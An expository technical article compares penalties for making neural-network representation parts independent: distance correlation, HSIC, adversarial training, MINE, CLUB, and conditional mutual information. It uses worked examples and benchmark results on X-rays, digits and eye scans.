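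$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,z^2) = \mathbb{E}[z^3] - \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 0$$

because the positive and negative values cancel. The penalty is zero, yet anyone who knows $z$ knows $z^2$ exactly. The two features share $H(1/3) = 0.92$ bits, which is all the information that $z^2$ contains.

Orthogonality is a different requirement from independence, although people often use the word loosely to mean both. Two directions in activation space are orthogonal if they are at right angles, whatever the data. For example, a representation that stores the patient's sex twice, as $(s, s)$, has two perpendicular axes that contain identical information. Orthogonal directions are guaranteed to give uncorrelated readings only if the activations have first been transformed so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Even then, the readings may depend on each other nonlinearly.

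*Independence* is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021) states that two variables are independent if and only if all bounded continuous functions of them are uncorrelated. In the example, squaring the first feature would reveal the relationship. Testing every function separately is impossible, but a penalty can use a measure that covers a large enough family of functions in a single calculation.

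### Comparing images in pairs

*Distance correlation* does this by comparing images with one another. If two X-rays that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$, the parts are related. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, define it as follows. Let $a_{kl}$ be the distance between images $k$ and $l$ in $z_1$. Subtract the average of row $k$ and the average of column $l$, and add back the average of the whole table:

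$$A_{kl} = a_{kl} - \bar a_{k\cdot} - \bar a_{\cdot l} + \bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Do the same with the distances in $z_2$ to get $B_{kl}$. The distance correlation is then the square root of

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2(z_1,z_2) = \frac{\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}B_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}^2\;\sum_{k,l}B_{kl}^2}}$$

Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1. For whole distributions with finite means, it is zero only if the two parts are independent. For $z$ and $z^2$ above, it is 0.56. The two vectors can have different lengths, and doubling all the activations in one part doesn't change the result. Each training step computes the two tables of pairwise distances for the current batch, and the gradient passes through them to the encoder. The size of each table grows with the square of the batch size.

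The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) uses similarities instead of distances. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two vectors are, such as the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b)=\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Let $K$ hold the similarities of all pairs of images in $z_1$, and $L$ those in $z_2$. With $N$ images, the standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac1N\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

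where multiplying by $H$ subtracts averages and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) explains what this computes: it transforms each part into a set of nonlinear features, often infinitely many, and measures the total squared covariance between the two sets. If the kernel is just the dot product, the features are the original entries, and HSIC reduces to the covariance penalty. For many other kernels, including the Gaussian, it is zero only under independence.

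HSIC is much easier to estimate than mutual information. According to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024), the estimation error for a fixed bounded kernel shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. But the value of HSIC depends on the kernel's width, $\sigma$. A very wide Gaussian behaves like the dot product and misses nonlinear relationships, while a very narrow one treats every image as similar only to itself, so a normalised HSIC would be near 1 for any data. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between samples. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which studies representations with many entries at exactly zero, instead uses the standard deviation of the positive activations.

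Unlike mutual information, HSIC is also sensitive to scale. If the encoder shrinks all its outputs towards a single point, every similarity approaches 1 and HSIC approaches zero. The classifiers can compensate with larger weights, so the penalty falls even though the parts share as much information as before. Dividing by the HSIC of each part with itself, or fixing the scale of the activations, mostly prevents this. Distance correlation is already normalised and has no kernel width to choose. The two measures are otherwise closely related, and *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) cites work on the equivalence of distance-based and kernel-based tests of dependence.

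### Training against an adversary

Another approach trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the nuisance signal from the representation, and trains the encoder to make those predictions less accurate. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) developed this approach in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* for classifiers that had to work on a new kind of image, such as real photographs after training on synthetic ones. Their adversary predicted which of the two kinds each image was. In the X-ray example, it would predict whether the patient was a man or a woman.

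There is no split here. Both classifiers read the same representation $z$, and the adversary adjusts its weights to lower its own error, $\mathcal{L}_2$. The encoder's weights $\theta$ change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_1}{\partial\theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_2}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the learning rate. The minus sign before $\lambda$ makes the encoder raise the adversary's error while it lowers the error for effusion. Ganin and Lempitsky implement this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, the layer leaves the activations unchanged. On the backward pass, which computes the gradients, it multiplies them by $-\lambda$. Ordinary software can then train all three networks together.

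The adversary's error also gives an estimate of mutual information. In the notation of this example,

$$I(z;\text{sex}) \ge H(\text{sex}) - \mathcal{L}_2$$

so if the sexes are equally common, an adversary with an error of 0.2 nats shows that $z$ contains at least $0.69 - 0.2 = 0.49$ nats about sex. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, list the general form of this inequality among the standard lower bounds on mutual information.

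Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Concept Removal* that adversaries are hard to train because their gradients may vanish or become unstable. They replace the adversary's error with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector of a linear probe for the unwanted concept. If the representation contains nothing that helps the probe, that vector should shrink to zero. The encoder could also change the vector's length by rescaling the activations, so they add a layer that fixes their scale.

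Their experiments suggest that the choice of layer for the penalty also matters. They trained networks on handwritten digits over striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. With the penalty on the layer before the output, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but a third reached only 84%. The third network's middle layers were much wider than the layer with the penalty, and adding a penalty on the widest of them raised its accuracy to about 98%.

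### Estimating mutual information with a critic

An adversary needs a label to predict. To estimate the mutual information between two vectors, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a network $T$, usually called the critic, to recognise which values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ belong together. Their estimator, MINE, rests on an inequality that holds for any critic:

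$$I(z_1;z_2) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(z_1,z_2)}[T(z_1,z_2)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(z_1)p(z_2)}\big[e^{T(z_1,z_2)}\big]$$

The first average is over pairs from the same image and the second over pairs from unrelated images. When researchers use MINE as a penalty, training alternates between the critic and the encoder:

1. Encode a batch of images to get matching pairs $(z_1,z_2)$.
2. Shuffle the $z_2$ vectors among the images to get unrelated pairs.
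3. Adjust the critic to increase the right-hand side, and repeat on further batches.
4. Hold the critic fixed and adjust the encoder to reduce the classification errors plus $\lambda$ times the estimate.

For example, suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the effusion and sex labels, coded so that they agree in 95% of images. Unrelated pairs agree half the time, so agreement is 1.9 times as common in real pairs and disagreement 0.1 times as common. The best critic outputs the logarithms of these ratios, 0.64 and −2.30. The first average is $0.95\cdot0.64 - 0.05\cdot2.30 = 0.49$. The second is $\tfrac12(1.9+0.1)=1$, whose logarithm is zero. The estimate is therefore 0.49 nats, the true value. A critic with smaller outputs, 0.3 and −0.3, would give only 0.23.

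The logarithm in the second term biases gradients computed from small batches. Its gradient is a ratio with a batch average in the denominator, and the expected value of a ratio differs from the ratio of the expected values. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by using a moving average over recent batches in the denominator.

### Why lowering a lower bound can fail

MINE gives a lower bound on mutual information. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) explains that restricting the critic to a particular kind of network can only reduce the estimate, at least when there are enough samples. A lower bound is useful for increasing mutual information, because the true value must be at least as high as the bound. To reduce mutual information, we need an upper bound, because a low estimate from MINE may mean either that the two parts share little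 information or that the critic has failed to find what they share.

The encoder's updates can cause such a failure. In the two-label example, suppose the critic is optimal and the encoder then reverses the sign of $z_1$ while the effusion classifier reverses its weight, which leaves the diagnoses unchanged. Matching pairs now agree only 5% of the time, and the old critic's estimate falls to $0.05\cdot0.64-0.95\cdot2.30=-2.16$ nats. But the mutual information is still 0.49 nats, because a label that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right. Once the critic has relearned the relationship, the encoder can reverse the sign again. Adversarial training has the same weakness, since an encoder can raise the adversary's error by making it confidently wrong.

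The encoder may also store information in a form that the critic cannot detect. If women have $z=0$ and men have $z=1$ or $z=-1$ equally often, a linear critic trained with cross-entropy does best by giving everyone a probability of one half. Its error is then the same as if $z$ contained no information about sex, although the absolute value of $z$ reveals it completely.

Both problems shrink if the critic is flexible and well trained for the current encoder. Müller and Berens therefore trained their critic on further batches after each encoder update. This tightens the bound in practice, but no finite amount of critic training guarantees that it is tight.

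### An upper bound, and when it stops being one

Cheng and colleagues propose a penalty that approaches mutual information from above, the *contrastive log-ratio upper bound* (CLUB):

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_1,z_2)}[\log p(z_2 \mid z_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(z_1)p(z_2)}[\log p(z_2 \mid z_1)]$$

CLUB takes how well $z_1$ predicts the $z_2$ of its own image and subtracts how well it predicts the $z_2$ of a random image. Mutual information has the same first term but subtracts $\mathbb{E}[\log p(z_2)]$. Since $p(z_2)$ is the average of $p(z_2\mid z_1)$ over all $z_1$, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts the same amount or less. It therefore cannot be smaller than the mutual information. The two are equal only if the parts are independent, and then both are zero.

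The bound can be loose. For the two labels that agree in 95% of images, CLUB is $0.45\cdot\ln 19 = 1.32$ nats, while the true mutual information is 0.49 nats. For a penalty, this looseness matters less than the guarantee that pushing CLUB to zero would also push mutual information to zero.

The guarantee requires the true conditional distribution $p(z_2\mid z_1)$, which is unknown for a trained encoder. The variational form, vCLUB, replaces it with a network $q(z_2\mid z_1)$, trained to give high probability to the values of $z_2$ that occur with each $z_1$. As with MINE, training alternates between improving $q$ on the current batch and adjusting the encoder, with $q$ held fixed, to reduce the estimate. Comparing each image with a single random partner, rather than the whole batch, makes the calculation faster and leaves the estimate correct on average.

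With $q$ in place of the true distribution, the estimate may fall below the mutual information. Writing $q(z_1,z_2)$ for $q(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_1)$, the difference works out to

$$I_{\mathrm{vCLUB}} - I = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_1)p(z_2)\,\|\,q(z_1,z_2)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_1,z_2)\,\|\,q(z_1,z_2)\big)$$

so vCLUB is an upper bound exactly when $q$ is at least as close to the real joint distribution as to the distribution for independent parts. Cheng and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient. They also show that if it fails, the error is smaller than the remaining divergence between $q$ and the true conditional distribution, so a well-trained $q$ cannot be far wrong.

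Suppose $q$ predicts that the two labels agree with probability $a$. Then vCLUB is $0.45\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which drops below the true 0.49 nats once $a$ is less than about 75%. If $q$ predicts only 60% agreement, for example, vCLUB is 0.18. If the encoder reverses the sign of $z_1$ before an accurate $q$ has adapted, vCLUB falls from 1.32 to −1.32 while the mutual information does not change. The condition is therefore most likely to fail just after the encoder changes, which is when training uses the estimate.

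Users of the method sometimes omit this condition. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), for example, present vCLUB as an upper bound without qualification in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, where they use it to separate "causal" from "spurious" features of skin lesions. On one dataset, the penalty reduced the estimated mutual information from 0.35 to 0.07 and raised balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 80.5%. The gain in accuracy is useful, but the low estimate is poor evidence of independence because training minimised the same kind of estimate. A separately trained probe would be a better check.

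Cheng and colleagues tested several mutual-information estimators in a network with one part for an image's content and another for its domain, meaning the dataset it came from. They trained the content classifier on labelled handwritten digits and tested it on an altered version of those digits, for which it had no labels. Accuracy was 93.7% with CLUB, 88.4% with MINE and 59.9% for a classifier trained on the original digits alone. Two other upper bounds gave only about 76%, less than any of the three lower bounds tested, so using an upper bound is evidently not enough. One was numerically unstable in training, and the other depends on a good approximation to the overall distribution of $z_2$, which is hard to obtain. They do not report results for the same network without a mutual-information term, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

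### More than two parts

A network may need separate parts for effusion, sex, age and the hospital's scanner. Penalising dependence between every pair of parts can miss dependence that only appears among three or more. For example, the two fair coins and the record of whether they match are independent in pairs but not as a set of three. *Rectified LpJEPA* reports the average normalised HSIC over all pairs of features, which would be zero for these three variables.

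*Total correlation* extends mutual information to this case. It measures how far the joint distribution of all the parts is from the one they would have if all were independent:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z_1,\dots,z_k) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(z_1,\dots,z_k)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i p(z_i)\Big) = \sum_i H(z_i) - H(z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

For the coins, the separate entropies add up to three bits and the joint entropy is two, so the total correlation is one bit. With two parts, total correlation equals mutual information.

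The critic from MINE can estimate total correlation too, since the underlying inequality works for any two distributions. The only change is to shuffle every part separately when making the unrelated examples. Another way is to build the quantity up one part at a time:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z_1,z_2,z_3) = I(z_1;z_2) + I\big((z_1,z_2);z_3\big)$$

Ten parts then require nine terms instead of one for each of the 45 pairs, though the later terms involve increasingly long vectors. Either way, the problems with lower bounds remain.

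### A comparison on digits, X-rays and eye scans

Müller and Berens compared several of these penalties on three datasets, each with its own concept and nuisance:

- handwritten digits, where the concept was whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9 and the nuisance was thin or thick writing;
- the chest X-rays, with effusion and sex;
- scans of the retina, where the concept was drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the nuisance was a filter that they applied to some of the images.

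In every case, the two labels agreed in 95% of the training images. Besides the penalties, they tested *rebalancing*, which repeats images with the rare label combinations until the two labels, such as sex and effusion, are no longer correlated. They also combined rebalancing with each penalty.

The table gives the AUROC for the concept on test images with the correlation reversed, where guessing scores 50. For the X-rays, it also gives the accuracy of a probe that predicted sex from $z_1$, or from the single representation in adversarial training. The probe gave each image the majority label of its 30 nearest neighbours and was tested on images with no correlation between sex and effusion, so 50% is chance. The last column gives the training time on the X-rays.

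| Method | Digits (AUROC) | X-rays (AUROC) | Eye scans (AUROC) | Sex read from $z_1$ (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69 | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 | 61 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76 | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54 | 3 |
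| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52 | 52 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 | 50 | 23 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did as well as the best penalties. The scores of 84 and 85 are indistinguishable, since each varied by three to five points between training runs. But the probe could still predict sex from $z_1$ with 67% accuracy after rebalancing, and hardly at all after MINE. Similarly, after rebalancing it could detect thick writing with 84% accuracy and the filter with 80%. Rebalancing makes the nuisance useless for predicting the concept, which discourages the network from relying on it but does not penalize the network for encoding it. Rebalancing could therefore be enough for a robust diagnosis, but not for interpreting $z_1$ as a representation of effusion.

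Separating the parts improved the diagnosis on X-rays in which sex and effusion were uncorrelated. AUROC rose from 79 with ordinary training to 88 with each of MINE, rebalancing, and distance correlation plus rebalancing. The images therefore contained more evidence of effusion than the ordinary encoder had put into $z_1$.

Distance correlation alone barely helped on the X-rays, yet it was among the best methods after rebalancing. One likely reason is that the labels are dependent in the original data, so the penalty would apply even to accurate parts. Batch size may also matter. Each batch of 50 X-rays had only two or three whose labels disagreed, and distance correlation is computed separately for each batch. MINE's critic learns across many batches, which might explain why MINE worked without rebalancing.

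MINE's results also weaken the objection to lower bounds. A separate probe, not used in training, recovered almost no information about sex from $z_1$, so the penalty had removed the information rather than just lowering the critic's estimate of it. But MINE was much slower, taking 501 minutes on the digits, compared with three for distance correlation plus rebalancing.

The advantage of all these methods depends on how strong the correlation is. Müller and Berens repeated the experiment with weaker and stronger links between the labels. On the digits, no method did much better than ordinary training until the labels agreed more than about 85% of the time. On the eye scans, the methods began to help at around 90%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and 40 to 50 on the eye scans. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%.

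The experiment was easy in one respect, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ had only two entries each. In two dimensions, a critic has a small space to search and a nearest-neighbour probe has plenty of close neighbours, which helps both the penalty and the check on it. With distance correlation and rebalancing, $z_1$ collapsed to a line and so used only one of its two dimensions. Layers in ordinary networks have hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes mutual information much harder to measure. Müller and Berens list larger representations among the things still to test.

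### A penalty that ignores which values belong together

Their benchmark also included a penalty based on *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a kernel measure of how different two distributions are. It did badly. On the reversed X-rays, AUROC was 49, and a probe could still read sex from $z_1$ with 82% accuracy. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula points to a more basic problem:

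$$D_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[k\big(z_1^{(i)},z_1^{(j)}\big)+k\big(z_2^{(i)},z_2^{(j)}\big)\Big] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k\big(z_1^{(i)},z_2^{(j)}\big)$$

This formula compares the distribution of $z_1$ with the distribution of $z_2$. It ignores which values of the two parts occur together in the same image, although independence depends on this. Shuffling the $z_2$ vectors among the images would destroy any dependence between the parts but leave every sum unchanged.

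Used as a penalty, this formula can even reward the wrong solution. Its value would be slightly negative if $z_1$ and $z_2$ were identical for every image, but large if they were independent and one had a much wider spread than the other. Training therefore pushes the two parts towards the same distribution, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to give them the same content.

The results for the eye scans fit this account. With rebalancing alone, a probe could read the filter from $z_1$ with 80% accuracy and drusen from $z_2$ with 54%. Adding the MMD penalty raised these figures to 96% and 80%, so the two parts became nearly interchangeable. On the digits, the penalty raised the accuracy of reading writing style from $z_1$ from 84% to 98%. On the X-rays, however, the accuracy for sex fell from 67% to 60%. The explanation assumes that the code follows the published formula.

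MMD can measure dependence if it compares the right distributions. Comparing real pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ with shuffled pairs gives HSIC, for a suitable kernel. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) gives estimators for both MMD and HSIC, and only the HSIC estimator multiplies the similarity of two images in one part by their similarity in the other. Another option is to compare the distribution of $z_1$ among men with that among women. The benchmark tested neither comparison, so its poor scores for MMD are not evidence against kernel penalties in general.

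## What happens to such a penalty when the concepts themselves are correlated?

A penalty on mutual information pushes $z_1$ and $z_2$ to share nothing. But in the X-ray training data, the labels for effusion and sex share 0.71 bits, so two accurate parts must share at least that much. Call the labels $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $z_1$ determines $s_1$ and $z_2$ determines $s_2$, we can compute each label from its own part, and the data processing inequality gives

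$$I(z_1;z_2) \ge I(s_1;s_2)$$

Reducing the penalty to zero on correlated data therefore destroys information about at least one label, even though the training data include correct labels for both properties. Funke and colleagues give a longer proof of the same result.

We can also put a number on the loss. Attaching $s_1$ to $z_1$ increases what the two parts share by at most $H(s_1 \mid z_1)$, the uncertainty that $z_1$ leaves about its label, and the same goes for $s_2$ and $z_2$. The enlarged parts contain both labels, so they share at least $I(s_1;s_2)$. Hence

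$$H(s_1 \mid z_1) + H(s_2 \mid z_2) \ge I(s_1;s_2) - I(z_1;z_2)$$

With $I(z_1;z_2)=0$, the X-ray parts would leave at least 0.71 of the two total bits of uncertainty about the two labels unresolved. The inequality doesn't determine how this loss divides between effusion and sex.

Independence is the wrong goal for correlated concepts. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, describe a representation of fruit with one part for shape and another for colour. If the shape part indicates a banana, the fruit is probably yellow, however well the encoder separates the two properties. They instead require that the shape part add no information about colour once we know the shape. In the X-ray example, this means $I(z_1;\text{sex} \mid \text{effusion})=0$. A $z_1$ that encodes effusion perfectly and nothing else meets this condition, although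 it still predicts sex on the training images.

Funke and colleagues turn the same idea into a penalty on conditional mutual information (CMI), with two conditions:

$$I(z_1;z_2 \mid s_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(z_1;z_2 \mid s_2) = 0$$

### A regression that can be worked by hand

Funke and colleagues compare the two penalties on a problem with an exact solution. Two quantities, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.8. The model receives only noisy readings, $x_1 = s_1 + n_1$ and $x_2 = s_2 + n_2$, and has to estimate both quantities. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its printed results follow from 0.1, so the calculations below use 0.1.

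Ordinary regression minimises the squared error, which gives

$$\hat s_1 = 0.81\,x_1 + 0.14\,x_2$$

and the mirror image for $\hat s_2$. The weight on $x_2$ uses the correlation to offset noise in $x_1$, just as a classifier uses sex when an X-ray is blurred.

Now suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ must have zero mutual information. For normally distributed variables, this is the same as zero correlation. The best solution transforms the readings until they are uncorrelated and then rescales them:

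$$\hat s_1 = 1.07\,x_1 - 0.46\,x_2$$

The negative weight removes the correlation between the estimates, but the true quantities are correlated, so the estimates are wrong even on the training data. The estimate of $s_1$ is 0.61 if both readings are 1, and 1.53 if $x_2$ is −1 instead.

For zero CMI, write $z_1 = ax_1+bx_2$ and $z_2 = cx_1+dx_2$. Once we know $s_1$, the reading $x_1$ varies only with its noise, which has variance 0.1. The reading $x_2$ keeps a variance of 0.46: 0.36 from the part of $s_2$ that $s_1$ does not predict, plus 0.1 from noise. The readings are then independent of each other. The same holds with the roles exchanged when we know $s_2$, so the two conditions become

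$$0.10\,ac + 0.46\,bd = 0, \qquad 0.46\,ac + 0.10\,bd = 0$$

These equations hold simultaneously only if $ac$ and $bd$ are both zero, so each reading can contribute to only one part. The prediction errors then assign $x_1$ to $z_1$ and $x_2$ to $z_2$. Either condition alone would still allow some mixing.

The best estimate from one reading is $\hat s_1 = 0.909\,x_1$, because $1/1.1 = 0.909$. Funke and colleagues print the identity matrix for this solution, but the identity matrix would explain 90.0% of the variance rather than the 90.9% they report. The table shows the variance explained at three test correlations. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the same formulas.

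| Training objective | Correlation 0.8, as in training (%) | Correlation 0 (%) | Correlation −0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 91.9 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Zero mutual information | 69.8 | 65.0 | 60.1 |
| Zero CMI | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The CMI solution does one percentage point worse on the training distribution, but its performance doesn't drop when the correlation changes, because neither estimate uses the other reading. Penalizing plain mutual information gives the worst estimates in every column.

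The two failures have different causes. Without noise, ordinary regression would recover both quantities exactly, whatever their correlation. Requiring zero mutual information would still limit the model to explaining 80% of the training variance, because that limit comes from the correlation itself. Funke and colleagues find that ordinary regression's performance drops most under a shift when the training correlation is strong and the noise is moderate.

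### Shuffling among examples with the same label

For a deep network, nobody can calculate CMI exactly. Funke and colleagues use a discriminator, a network much like the critic in MINE, but train it on examples that share a label:

1. Encode a batch of images and select those with one value of one label, such as the patients with an effusion.
2. Keep the real pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ from these patients, and make false pairs by shuffling $z_2$ among them.
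3. Train the discriminator to tell real pairs from false ones, given the label.
4. Train the encoder to predict both labels while making the discriminator fail.
5. Repeat for every value of every label.

If $z_1$ contains information about the patient's sex beyond what effusion implies, the two parts of a real pair will indicate the same sex, while those of some false pairs will not. The discriminator can use this mismatch, so the encoder has to remove the extra information. Shuffling over the whole batch would also let the discriminator use the ordinary correlation between sex and effusion, which will be present in the parts if they are accurate.

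When the correlation is strong, such disagreements are rare. In the X-ray data, 95% of the patients with an effusion are men, so only about one false pair in ten combines a man with a woman. A batch of 50 would contain roughly one woman with an effusion. The method also needs labels with few values, so a user would have to divide age into bands, and it takes more computation as the number of labels and values grows. An image does not need both labels, though, since each shuffle uses only one.

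Funke and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, with grey patches over parts of the image. A patch can make an 8 look like a 3, but the two digits usually matched in training, so a network could use one to help classify the other. When this correlation shifted, accuracy fell with ordinary training and with a penalty on mutual information, but stayed much steadier with the CMI penalty.

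The next experiment used photographs of celebrities, selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. The correlation between the two labels was 0.8. The table gives the percentage of errors in each group, on images with the same correlation.

| Training objective | Unsmiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Unsmiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
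| Ordinary | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
| Mutual information penalty | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
| CMI penalty | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

If the four groups were equally common, the average error would be about 23% with ordinary training, 22% with the mutual information penalty and 16% with the CMI penalty. The mutual information penalty makes the network worse on common combinations than on rare ones. The linear example suggests that this happens because a negative weight on the other property makes the classifier more confident when the two properties disagree and less confident when they agree. On a test set made mostly of rare combinations, this bias could be mistaken for robustness.

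The CMI penalty did not separate the two properties completely, since errors were still more than twice as common in the rare groups. But it did better than the mutual information penalty, even at reducing mutual information. In networks that used one number for each part, tested on images where sex and smiling were uncorrelated, the estimated mutual information between the parts was 0.30 after ordinary training, 0.11 with the mutual information penalty and 0.04 with the CMI penalty.

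### Correlations hidden inside a label

Conditioning on a label assumes that examples with the same label are interchangeable. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) studies data where this assumption fails. One task is to classify coloured handwritten digits as even or odd. In training, 90% of the 4s and 3s are red, and 90% of the 8s, 2s and 9s are blue. Parity and colour are nearly independent, with only about 0.01 bits of mutual information, but within each parity, the digit and its colour share about half a bit.

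A network can exploit this *hidden correlation*. A 3 resembles an 8, but most 3s are red and most 8s are blue, so colour helps to tell them apart. Conditioning on parity does not solve the problem. Let $m_1$ be the subtype, here the digit. If $z_1$ identifies the subtype and $z_2$ identifies the colour, the data processing inequality applies within each parity:

$$I(z_1;z_2 \mid s_1) \ge I(m_1;s_2 \mid s_1) > 0$$

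A perfect CMI penalty must therefore destroy information about either the digit or the colour. The network could still get parity right, since a $z_1$ that contained only the correct parity would satisfy the penalty. The penalty does harm when images are ambiguous. A calibrated score for "odd" is less certain for an 8 that resembles a 3 than for a 2, so the score varies with the digit and hence correlates with colour. The penalty then pushes the encoder to remove useful evidence.

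In one of Hu and Chen's artificial datasets with four properties, accuracy also fell for a property with no subtypes. Ordinary training predicted it with 99.9% accuracy, but training with CMI given the label reduced this to 52.5%, even with the training correlations unchanged. The property was correlated with the subtypes of another property, and the inequality allows the loss to fall on either.

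#### Finding the subtypes

Subtypes usually aren't labeled, so Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, estimates them in order to shuffle among examples of the same subtype. It first trains the encoder without a penalty, then groups the values of $z_1$ within each label into clusters, choosing the number of clusters automatically. The penalty then shuffles $z_2$ only within a cluster. As training continues, CoDID regroups the examples by splitting some clusters and merging others.

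A bad cluster can make the next clustering worse. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of 3s and 9s, and 75% of the 3s but only 25% of the 9s are red. Red 3s then make up 37.5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled ones. To make the two sets look alike, the encoder has to make 3s and 9s harder to tell apart, so the next round of clustering is even less likely to separate them.

CoDID therefore gives each shuffled pair a weight. In this example, weights of 1.5 for red 3s and blue 9s, and 0.5 for blue 3s and red 9s, would restore the real proportions. Since the digits are unknown, a small network estimates the weights. The method takes a trial step with them, checks how well the altered representation still predicts the label and reconstructs the image, and adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Examples that receive different weights probably belong to different subtypes, so CoDID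 also uses the weights to help split clusters.

Splitting one subtype into several clusters loses no information, but it can hide the nuisance from the penalty. If the red 3s and blue 3s formed separate clusters, shuffling would never pair a red digit with a blue one, and colour could stay in $z_1$ unpenalised. This is a risk at the start of training, when Hu and Chen's representations of digits separated clearly by colour. They show on artificial data that such clusters can merge as training proceeds.

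The table gives accuracy on seven datasets. The image tests reverse the training correlations, and the sensor tests use people or operating conditions absent from training.

| Task | Ordinary training (%) | Mutual information penalty (%) | CMI given the label (%) | Best of 14 comparison methods (%) | CoDID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 79.2 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| Coloured clothing | 77.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
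| Dogs on backgrounds | 55.6 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| Activity (UCI-HAR) | 71.2 | 74.9 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Activity (RealWorld) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Activity (HHAR) | 80.8 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.4 |
| Machine faults | 72.7 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 90.7 |

Hu and Chen report an average gain of 7.8 percentage points over the best competing method on each dataset. The best competitor varies, so the average gain over any single method is larger. CMI given the label did worse than ordinary training on all three image datasets, where the experimenters had built in strong hidden correlations.

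CoDID can improve accuracy even when its clusters match the true subtypes poorly. Its clusters matched the true digits with 82% accuracy but the 20 dog breeds with only 26%, although the dogs showed the largest gain. A simpler version with fixed clusters reached 64.9% on the dogs, so even crude groups seem to help. The parts also still overlap. On coloured digits with no correlation, the estimated mutual information between them was 0.30, compared with 0.22 for the plain mutual information penalty and 0.41 for ordinary training. CoDID suits prediction better than interpretation because it keeps more of the useful information but doesn't fully separate the parts.

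### Why a flawed penalty can still work

MINE was among the best methods in Müller and Berens's benchmark, as it had been in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024). By the reasoning above, it should have failed in Müller and Berens's benchmark, because the labels agreed in 95% of training images. Most likely, the penalty was traded off against the classification errors and never reached zero. This explanation is inferred from the loss function, and neither benchmark tested it.

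If each part determines its own label, their mutual information divides exactly into three terms:

$$I(z_1;z_2) = I(s_1;s_2) + I(s_1;z_2 \mid s_2) + I(z_1;z_2 \mid s_1)$$

The data fix the first term, which is 0.49 nats for the X-rays. The encoder can reduce only the other two, which measure what the parts share beyond the link between the labels. So as long as the classifiers stay accurate, a penalty on mutual information has much the same effect as one on CMI.

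Whether the classifiers stay accurate depends on the weight $\lambda$. By the earlier inequality, lowering the mutual information one nat below $I(s_1;s_2)$ raises the sum of the two classification errors by at least one nat. Müller and Berens's loss averages those errors, so the classification term rises by at least half a nat while the penalty term falls by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below one half, removing label information therefore always increases the total loss. This argument assumes an exact estimate of the mutual information and images clear enough to determine both labels, so it is only a guide for real X-rays.

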